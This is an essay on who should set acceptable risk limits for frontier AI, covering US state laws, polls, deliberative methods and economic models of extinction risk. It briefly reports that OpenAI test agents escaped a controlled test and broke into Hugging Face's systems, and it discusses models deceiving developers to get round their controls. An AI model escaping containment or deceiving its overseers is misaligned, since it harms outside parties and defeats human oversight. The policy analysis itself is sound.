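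The Act turns a company's own promises into legal duties. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. That would have given some force to pledges like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026. But the developer chooses the thresholds in its framework and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public might therefore see a model before the rule that allowed its release. The final Act is also weaker than earlier drafts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators removed outside audits and whistleblower protections, and lowered the fines.

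The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the law applies from 1 January 2027, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the duties on frameworks and audits begin at the start of 2028.

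The auditor must check whether the developer complies with its framework and, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, whether the senior staff responsible for it have real power. The developer then publishes a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and security details. This process should expose a company that ignores its own rules, but a company with weak rules could pass by following them. An auditor who finds a failure has no power to block the model's release.

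California's SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025, likewise requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, addresses who should check those developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that a state agency must act by 1 January 2028 to select and oversee "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The law's official summary does not mention any requirement that developers use them. An early draft would have let private bodies certify models and given the makers of certified models some protection in court. Under a related bill, AB 1405, a state agency could investigate registered AI auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general, CalMatters reports.

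| Law | At or before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification, evaluation and risk reduction | Commission can seek restriction or recall, backed by fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework and risk summary | Incident reports, fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework and risk summary | Yearly outside audit, incident reports, fines |
| California SB 53 | Published framework | Incident reports |
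| California SB 813 | No duty on developers | State-selected bodies assess risks |
| California AB 1405 | No duty on developers | State can discipline auditors |

The states rely heavily on incident reports to correct mistakes. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts this with 15 days in California. New York's definition of an incident is narrow. If a model broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had used deception to get round the developer's own controls. The deception must also have materially raised the risk of catastrophe and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified.

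### Expertise, capture and speed

Critics doubt that officials could understand a frontier model well enough to judge it. Supporters answer that an agency doesn't need to match the developer's knowledge, because it can make the developer run the tests and explain the results. Checking evidence still takes skill, but less than producing it. The agency can also hire outside experts and charge developers for its work, as New York will to fund the office that administers its Act.

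*Certified Safe* adds that with a computation threshold, the agency would have to review only the most capable models. That advantage may not last as training methods improve. The best language model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. Dangerous models could therefore fall below a fixed threshold, but lowering it would give the agency many more applications to review.

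The agency might also come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem political scientists call *regulatory capture*. Anderljung and colleagues warn that an agency with too little expertise is easier to capture because it depends on the companies for information. They suggest consulting many interest groups, using independent experts, rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before they work for a company they regulated. Some of these remedies conflict with the need for expertise. Few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for the developers. A long ban on returning to the industry would discourage some of them from joining the agency.

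Large companies can gain from regulation even when officials are honest, because a start-up may be unable to afford the tests. Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies for smaller developers. A fair comparison for a partly captured agency is a company that approves its own model. The agency could still be worse in one respect, because people may trust an official certificate more than the company's word.

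The objection about speed is harder to answer. The FDA's experts have 6 to 10 months to review a new drug, whereas OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning the public about it. If OpenAI had applied for approval on the day of the warning, a review as long as the FDA's would have ended between February and June 2027. If a model would save 100 lives a month, as in the earlier example, a delay of that length would result in 600 to 1,000 deaths. Officials may neglect these deaths because people will blame them more for a disaster than for a delay.

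An agency could shorten the wait by starting its review during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. Lawmakers could also set a deadline. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962. A deadline protects companies from an idle agency, but it also puts pressure on overworked reviewers to let doubtful products through.

Rules can also become outdated. A minimum score on a named test is easy to enforce, but it may mean little a year later, when models have changed. A general duty to prevent severe misuse lasts longer and leaves more to the judgement of officials and companies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) applies this old choice in regulatory theory to frontier AI. For a technology that changes this quickly, general duties with frequently revised tests seem better, but they need expert staff, whom critics doubt an agency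 could find.

Even a fast, expert and honest agency would have to decide how much risk is too much. New York's Act leaves the thresholds to developers, and a statute that required an agency to approve "safe" models without defining "safe" would leave the limit to the agency's officials. Their expertise would give them no more right to choose that limit, p*, for other people than a developer's engineers have. Officials can reply that a legislature gave them the job. That argument is stronger if the legislature also set a target level of risk, or if the officials stated a limit in public, as the American nuclear regulator did with its safety goals.

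## The view that the public should set the limit

On the democratic view, the people who would bear a risk should decide how large it may be. Understanding a risk does not entitle someone to accept it for others, just as a surgeon who knows the odds of an operation still needs the patient's consent.

The public would not have to judge whether a model's safeguards work. Experts could still estimate p, while citizens or their representatives set p*.

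### Consent when everyone is exposed

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with imposing a risk that never leads to harm. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk closes off safe options a person would otherwise have had, which restricts their autonomy even if they are never harmed. Others hold that only the harm matters. If they are right, a developer that paid for all the damage it caused would owe nothing to the people it endangered but did not harm.

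In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick points out a problem with relying on compensation. If people know that others may endanger them and pay for any injuries afterwards, many will live in fear, and those who are never injured will receive nothing for it. A developer also cannot compensate people who are killed.

Asking for consent in advance avoids these problems, but it works in a drug trial only because the researchers can leave out anyone who refuses. A developer can't do that when the risk is an engineered pandemic. If 99.999% of the world's 8 billion people agreed to an AI system's release, 80,000 would still refuse, and a rule of individual consent would give each of them a veto. Some could hold out for a large payment. Young children and people not yet born could not answer.

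A veto also harms people who did not agree to it. If one person's refusal blocked a model that would have saved 100 lives a month, the patients who died would not have consented to the veto. Supporters of consent usually reply that endangering someone is worse than failing to help them, so the patients' objection counts for less. Thierer and other supporters of permissionless innovation give that distinction much less weight.

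In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson proposes a replacement for individual consent. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this condition because most of the pedestrians whom drivers endanger also travel by car or bus and eat food that came by lorry. Allowing these exceptions also resolves Steigleder's worry that an unqualified right against imposed risk would rule out most of ordinary life.

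Frontier AI meets Hansson's criterion for some people but not for others. A hospital patient in Boston may face a greater risk of losing her records in a cyberattack but also get a faster diagnosis. A farmer with no internet connection shares the risk of a pandemic and may get almost nothing in return. A large total benefit does not make up for this under the criterion, because the system has to work to the farmer's advantage too.

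Someone has to judge whether the exchange is fair. On the democratic view, everyone exposed to the risk should have an equal say, accurate information and a real chance of stopping the activity. People who lose a vote have still not consented to the result, but defenders of the procedure say that it treats them as equals, which a chief executive's decision does not. That defence only covers people who had a vote. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if they chose the limit, they would impose it on the other 96%.

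### How people judge risks

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on nuclear power, tried to infer what risks the public accepts from those it already tolerated. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as flying, hunting and using electricity with the monetary value of their benefits. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as those imposed on them. He also estimated that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

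Starr's method assumes that people approve of the risks they live with. But a miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work in town, and a smoker in 1950 did not know the odds. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses. Participants rated the risk or benefit of 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. They then said how much safer each should be, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable.

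The participants thought that many of the current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption. They agreed with him that more beneficial activities could be riskier, and that voluntary risks could be higher than involuntary ones. But they set stricter limits for hazards that were new, poorly understood or hard to control. Involuntary risks tended to have these traits too, so the study can't show how much the lack of consent mattered on its own. A small group from one civic organisation in Oregon is also weak evidence about the public at large.

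Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reduces such traits to two main factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards score high on dread if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears them, and high on unfamiliarity if they are new, hard to observe, delayed in their effects or unknown to science. People wanted stricter regulation of hazards that scored higher on dread. Frontier AI would presumably score high on both factors.

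The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, whereas experts ranked it 20th. When Slovic and his colleagues asked lay people to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were somewhat like the technical estimates. Their risk ratings differed from the experts' because they also considered the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations, while experts' ratings followed the death figures much more closely. Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lack information but have a richer idea of risk, which includes legitimate concerns that experts tend to leave out.

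For example, two technologies might each cause an average of 10 deaths a year. One kills 10 of its own users every year. The other usually kills nobody, but has a 1% yearly chance of wiping out a town of 1,000 people who never used it. Someone can understand that the averages are equal and still want a stricter limit on the second.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is a clear case of an imposed risk. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. OpenAI had decided that the test was safe enough to run. Hugging Face, the company that was hacked, and the people who used its services bore part of the risk without being asked.

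Expecting a risk is different from agreeing to it, so OpenAI could not show that companies consented to attacks by saying that any company with computers on the internet expects them. Pedestrians who live beside a fast road also expect danger without agreeing to it. Security firms get a client's permission before trying to break into its network, and without it their work would usually be a crime.

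A public limit that applied only to releases would not have covered the break-in, because it happened during a test. The limit would have to apply to testing and internal use as well.

The break-in killed nobody, but it helped make AI safety a national issue. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) lists it first among the security breaches that had increased pressure on President Trump's hands-off policy. Slovic describes a similar reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused few if any deaths but enormously damaged the nuclear industry. He attributes this reaction to what he calls signal value, meaning that people treat an accident in a poorly understood system as a warning of worse ones.

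This can be a sensible way to update an estimate. Suppose someone thought in June that there was a 10% chance that developers' controls on their test agents were unreliable. Suppose also that the chance of a serious escape within a year is 50% if the controls are unreliable and 5% if they are reliable. After one such escape, the chance that the controls are unreliable rises to about 53%. An event with no casualties can therefore raise p a lot without changing p*.

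### What Americans said in autumn 2026

Several polls in September and October asked Americans about the pace of AI development. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Those saying it was developing too quickly included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. The rest were unsure or gave no answer.

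Support for stopping AI development depended on how pollsters described it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do. About 47% of people chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people in its poll with YouGov wanted to stop AI completely. These results are compatible because Quinnipiac's option was a temporary halt.

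In a second, larger Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government rules on AI, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

| Poll, with source | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, from CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | ±2.5 points |
| Reuters/Ipsos, from The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | ±3 points |
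| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | ±3.5 points |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | ±2.9 points |
| Reuters/Ipsos, from CNA | Six days to 5 October | 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters | ±2 points |

Many people also want the United States to compete in AI, but they choose safety when they have to pick one. Most respondents to the CBS poll thought the country must develop AI faster than China. Claims Journal reports that 69% in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to stay ahead of China, but that it was unclear how respondents ranked this against safety. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had asked people to make a similar choice directly, and 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

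Most Americans don't trust AI companies to decide alone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Most respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. In the CBS poll, people thought companies and government should share the responsibility.

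A Fox News poll of registered voters in May appears to contradict this, but its term "responsibility" is ambiguous. Balara (2026) reports that 54% wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility for AI, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for the states. Respondents may hold the industry responsible for the harm AI causes without wanting it to decide how much risk is acceptable.

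Public support for government rules coexists with doubts about the government. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes an earlier YouGov poll of 2,064 adults, two-thirds of whom expected government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress.

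Democracies already have elections for settling such disputes, and AI was an issue in the midterms of 3 November. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) quotes a Quinnipiac analyst who said that 7 in 10 people preferred a candidate who supported guardrails to one who wanted to move fast. But voters choose candidates for many reasons. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. An election result would therefore be hard to read as a mandate for any particular limit.

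None of these answers shows that people want to set the limit themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI is developed. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and technology companies came fourth. People who answer this way want to delegate the decision to experts and officials. That is compatible with the democratic view as long as the public chooses the delegates and can take the power back.

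The polls can't reveal the public's p* either. A person who wants AI to slow down may think disaster is likely, like Dana in the earlier example, or may accept very little risk, like Ada. Both would tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. To find their limits, researchers would have to hold the benefit constant and vary the probability of harm, as some have tried to do in an Australian survey.

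### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A telephone poll records what people think before they have spent much time on a question, whereas deliberative methods are meant to show what they would think after studying it.

In a citizens' assembly, organisers invite people at random and choose members who match the population in age, sex, education and similar traits. The members hear from experts and interested groups, discuss the evidence in small groups with a trained moderator, and vote on joint recommendations. A *deliberative poll*, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed, starts the same way, but its participants don't have to agree on anything. They answer the same questionnaire privately before and after the discussion, so researchers can measure how their views changed.

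*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, reports on two British citizens' juries held in 2019. Each had 18 members, who met for five days to consider whether an AI system should explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but they gave explanations at least as much weight for hiring and criminal justice. A general question about whether AI should be explainable would not have shown that their preferences depended on the use.

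Meta and Stanford ran a deliberative poll on chatbots in 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted that a chatbot might imitate a human or use a person's past conversations, as long as it was open about this with users. Meta sponsored the poll, which covered how chatbots should behave but not whether a company should release a dangerous model.

The People's Panel on AI was much smaller, with 11 randomly selected people who attended events around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI and a lasting role for citizens in decisions about it. Eleven people cannot represent a country, but their recommendations suggest people may ask for more of a say once they have spent time on the subject.

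A cheaper method is to put the briefing into the survey. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, describes the benefits of AI to respondents and then the concerns, such as that criminals or terrorists could use it to take down energy grids or control weapons. This reaches many more people than an assembly, but they don't discuss the issue with each other. The wording of the briefing also matters a great deal. The questionnaire calls some concerns "long term or hypothetical", which might reassure respondents, but adds that people who develop AI share these worries, which might alarm them.

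None of these groups chose a maximum probability of disaster, and developers were free to ignore what they recommended. An assembly could choose one if a legislature asked it to. Its members would hear the experts' range for p and a description of the benefits, and each would write down a limit. Suppose five members wrote 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The average is about 1.2%, mostly because one member wrote 5%. The median is 0.1%, and if every member had a veto, the limit would be 0%. The method of combining the limits can therefore matter as much as the members' views, and the legislature would have to choose it in advance.

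An assembly takes months, but it would not need to meet for every model. It could set a limit every few years, and an agency or auditor could apply that limit to each release.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks public fear is a poor basis for such limits. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when a possible outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10, so people would pay only 1.4 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of the shock as a 1% chance.

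If people think about AI disasters in this way, better safeguards would hardly change their minds. A developer might cut p from 1% to 0.01% and meet almost the same opposition, while the lives the model could have saved would still be lost. Fear can also lead people to choose a more dangerous option. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year.

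Sunstein also doubts that discussion always helps. He, David Schkade and Reid Hastie ran an experiment in which small groups of like-minded people from liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change and other political issues. Most of the groups became more extreme, but they had no moderator or balanced briefing. A citizens' assembly has both and mixes people with different views, so the result is more a reason to design assemblies carefully than to avoid them.

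In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied to Sunstein that people's judgements about risk express their values, including their views on which activities a good society should encourage. They argued that an expert agency that dismissed these judgements as errors would also be overriding those values. Sunstein answered that many of the disputed judgements are about facts, which people can get wrong. Both points can be true of the same person. Someone who overestimates the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic may also have a good reason to object when a company runs that risk without asking, and that reason would remain even if an expert corrected the estimate.

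Probability neglect is also less clearly a mistake when nobody knows the probability. The people in the shock experiment knew the exact odds. For a new model, there may be only a wide range of possible odds, and a person who focuses on how severe the harm would be is at least using what is better known.

The 2026 polls also suggest that the public isn't panicking. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same share as in August 2025, even though the Hugging Face break-in happened between the two polls. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents, although autonomous agents are the more frightening story. But none of the pollsters varied the probability of disaster, so their results can't show whether respondents would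 notice a change in it.

Part of Sunstein's objection also applies to a public that leaves p to the experts. To set p*, people have to tell small probabilities apart. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001) by describing a chemical plant whose risk of killing someone was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one figure gave similar judgements of the plant's safety, although the largest risk was 100 times the smallest. People could distinguish the levels only when the researchers added detailed comparisons with more familiar risks, such as car accidents. An assembly that meets for several days has time for such comparisons, but a poll question about whether AI is moving too fast does not include them.

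## The view that analysis should set the limit

If people can't easily tell small probabilities apart, asking them to choose a limit may not produce a sensible one. On the analytical view, an analyst should state the harms, benefits and values at stake and calculate the limit, p*, from those, rather than let anyone pick it by feel, whether they run a company, work for an agency or sit in a citizens' assembly.

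The calculation makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who objects to a limit of 1% can say that the analyst has overstated the benefit, understated the harm or ignored who suffers it, and other people can then check that complaint.

But analysts can reach very different limits. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. This bound doesn't account for the benefits of AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out future generations and calculates that people alive today could gain from accepting a risk of up to 97%.

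### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which extra rules apply, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. A developer can easily measure computation and forecast it before training starts, but computation is a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level, is a better guide because it concerns what the model can do. A risk threshold is the most direct because it concerns the harm itself.

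Koessler and colleagues propose a different use for each kind of threshold. Compute thresholds should identify models that need closer scrutiny, and capability thresholds should trigger safeguards or a pause. Risk thresholds would ideally determine whether a release goes ahead, but estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for that. They recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

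Suppose a regulator decides that a release may add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts then build a *risk model*, which traces the steps from an AI system's abilities to the harm. They estimate that 100 people a year would attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success without AI. A system that raised each person's chance to 11 in 1,000,000 would add 0.1 percentage points, ten times the limit. The capability threshold is then the ability to give attackers that much help, and a developer whose system reaches it must show that its safeguards would stop at least nine out of ten attackers.

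Staff can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack, so this method uses the uncertain estimate once, to set the threshold, instead of at every release. It also makes the analysts consider likelihood. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies seemed to focus much more on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm than on how likely that harm was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse a model can't get access to it.

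### Arguments for and against a numerical limit

A company that sees its risk estimate before choosing a limit has a strong incentive to decide that the estimate is acceptable. Stating the limit in advance prevents this. OpenAI's requirements for Astra illustrate the problem, because the company worked them out in the same 27 days in which it approved the model.

A numerical limit also lets a company treat different dangers consistently. Without one, it might tolerate ten times as many expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without noticing. A regulator that sets only the limit can let developers find the cheapest safeguards that meet it, so the rule does not become outdated when safeguards change.

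The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers don't have a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know most about what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Price recalls that NASA's managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor can easily steer the final figure. Regulators could also make their own estimates, though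 they would need more expertise.

Another objection is that setting a limit requires uncomfortable judgements, such as how much a life is worth. But a company that releases a model has already made those judgements, even if it has never written them down. This is a good reply to people who would rather have no numerical limit, but it is less helpful to someone who has to choose one.

### What the analyst has to decide

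A risk limit means little unless it specifies the harms and the period it covers. A company that allowed a 1% chance of each of ten independent disasters would accept almost a 10% chance of at least one. A limit on harm within 12 months would not cover harm from a weapon that took three years to build.

If the limit covers only the risk that a release adds, someone also has to decide what to compare the release with. Koessler and colleagues warn against assuming that rivals will soon release dangerous models anyway, because if every company assumed this, each could justify releasing a dangerous model on the grounds that others were about to.

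They then describe three trade-offs that data cannot settle. The first is how much harm a given benefit can justify. Shipping regulators borrowed an answer from aviation by comparing deaths with the industry's revenue. This would work badly for AI, because a company's revenue may include little of the value of a scientific discovery made with its model.

The second is whether a limit should be looser when safety is expensive. Many industries use two limits. Above the higher one, the activity must stop whatever the cost. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

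The third is how many safe models to hold back to avoid releasing a dangerous one. A cautious analyst will set a stricter limit to leave a margin for error, particularly if the harm is irreversible. Some regulators are also more cautious about larger accidents. Under a Dutch nuclear rule, for instance, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators make these choices because a company would be setting a limit on harm to other people. But regulators in other industries have rarely calculated their limits. Most seem to have copied them from another industry or country. In one survey, the loosest limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people was 100,000 times the strictest.

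### What experts think of thresholds

In autumn 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, worked with researchers from Oxford and elsewhere to survey experts about thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports responses to 98 statements from 166 of the 379 people invited. The scale ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

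The experts firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (average −1.43). They also leaned against governments doing so alone (−0.42) and were neutral about the two doing so together (−0.03). They preferred panels that also included academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). This differs from the view of Koessler and colleagues, although a regulator could still make the final decision after a panel had advised it. Jonas Schuett is an author of both papers.

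Most of the experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22), but their average response was zero on whether a model that exceeds a threshold should automatically be withheld. They also worried that companies would play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

The experts agreed less on how to justify a limit. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each got mild support, with averages of about 0.6. The experts were neutral (−0.02) about inferring a limit from the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, an approach close to Starr's in 1969.

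The survey is better evidence about policy specialists than about AI experts in general, since about 70% of invitees belonged to the OECD's network. It also included no direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea.

### The choice between growth and extinction

Even an analyst who knew every probability would need a risk attitude to set a limit. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), shows how much the limit depends on that attitude. In his models, AI may make everyone much richer but may also kill everyone.

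In the simplest case, death has a utility of zero. The chance of extinction is d, people's utility today is U(now), and their utility if AI goes well is U(new). People should accept the gamble if (1 − d)U(new) is greater than U(now), so the break-even risk is 1 − U(now)/U(new).

Jones sets U(now), the utility of life today, at 6. He starts from a typical estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, which is roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. He measures utility in units that make consumption multiplied by marginal utility (the value of one more dollar) equal 1.

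The next input is *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as a person gets richer. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much. The square-root utility used earlier has a relative risk aversion of 0.5, so all three values imply more caution.

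Suppose AI would raise everyone's consumption tenfold. If relative risk aversion is 1, utility rises from 6 to about 8.30, and the break-even risk of extinction is 1 − 6/8.30, or 28%. If risk aversion is 2, utility rises only to 6.90 and the break-even risk is 13%. If it is 3, utility rises to 6.495 and the break-even risk is 8%. The estimates of harm and benefit are the same throughout, but the least risk-averse person would accept more than three times as much risk as the most risk-averse.

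More wealth would hardly change the cautious answers. With a relative risk aversion of 2, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of at most 14%. With a relative risk aversion of 1, utility has no upper limit, so enough wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and economists commonly use risk aversion values above 1.

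People with the same relative risk aversion can also have different limits because their wealth differs. With a relative risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a risk of about 26% for a tenfold rise in consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept 6%. The poorer person gains more from the extra money and, on this measure, has slightly less to lose.

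### Jones's own figures

Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for every year it runs. If relative risk aversion is 1, society should run it for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, even at a relative risk aversion of 1. Jones describes both yearly risks as "completely made up", so the example is useful mainly for showing that a change of one percentage point in the risk estimate can matter as much as the choice of risk attitude.

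His second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table compares his break-even risks with those for the tenfold rise.

| Relative risk aversion | Tenfold rise in consumption | Jones: 10% yearly growth | Jones: infinite consumption | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jones uses 1.01) | 28% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
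| 2 | 13% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 8% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At the two higher values, Jones's limits for faster growth are stricter than those for the tenfold rise. In his model, people would get richer even without AI, and the benefits of growth take time to arrive.

If AI also halved the death rate, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years, and even the most cautious person in the table would accept a risk of about one in four. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and the 1% death rate brings the total discount rate to 2%. At that rate, a constant yearly utility has a present value of 50 years' worth. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5% and raises the present value to about 67 years' worth. The extra years alone justify a risk of about 25%, since 1 − 50/67 is about 0.25. Unlike extra money, extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer.

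People who disagree about how much extinction risk to accept may really disagree about how much AI will improve medicine. An analyst with a relative risk aversion of 2 would set the limit at 4.9%, or at 29% if they expected AI to halve the death rate.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit. If AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the limit falls towards zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because extinction would destroy a future of enormous value. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones's limit rises above 90%, since every later generation would live longer too. Few people who care about future generations would accept a 90% chance of extinction, which is a reason to distrust the model in that case.

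Jones also leaves out spending on safety, and says it may be best to delay AI until its risk is lower. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option to pause. A year later he reported that a coding error had affected his results on when to pause, and that the corrected results supported a pause in some cases. An analyst's limit can therefore be wrong through ordinary mistakes, like any other calculation, so other people need to be able to check it.

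### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives further, comparing building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so not building superintelligence is dangerous too.

His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching AI immediately then raises life expectancy if 1,400 × (1 − d) is more than 40, which is true for any d below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

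The 97% comes from treating 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40 years. Bostrom accepts that most people don't think like this, since few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore adds risk aversion over years of life, using a value of 0.26 from health economics. In the simple model, that value would lower the limit only to about 93%, but a value of 0.9 would lower it to about 30%.

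Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk if waiting could reduce it. When he adds safety progress to the model, waiting is often better, though usually for no more than a few years. In many cases the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment while researchers study the finished system. He also says developers should adjust the launch date in response to test results. As in Jones's model, people's interests differ, and other things being equal, those who are old, ill or poor should prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable.

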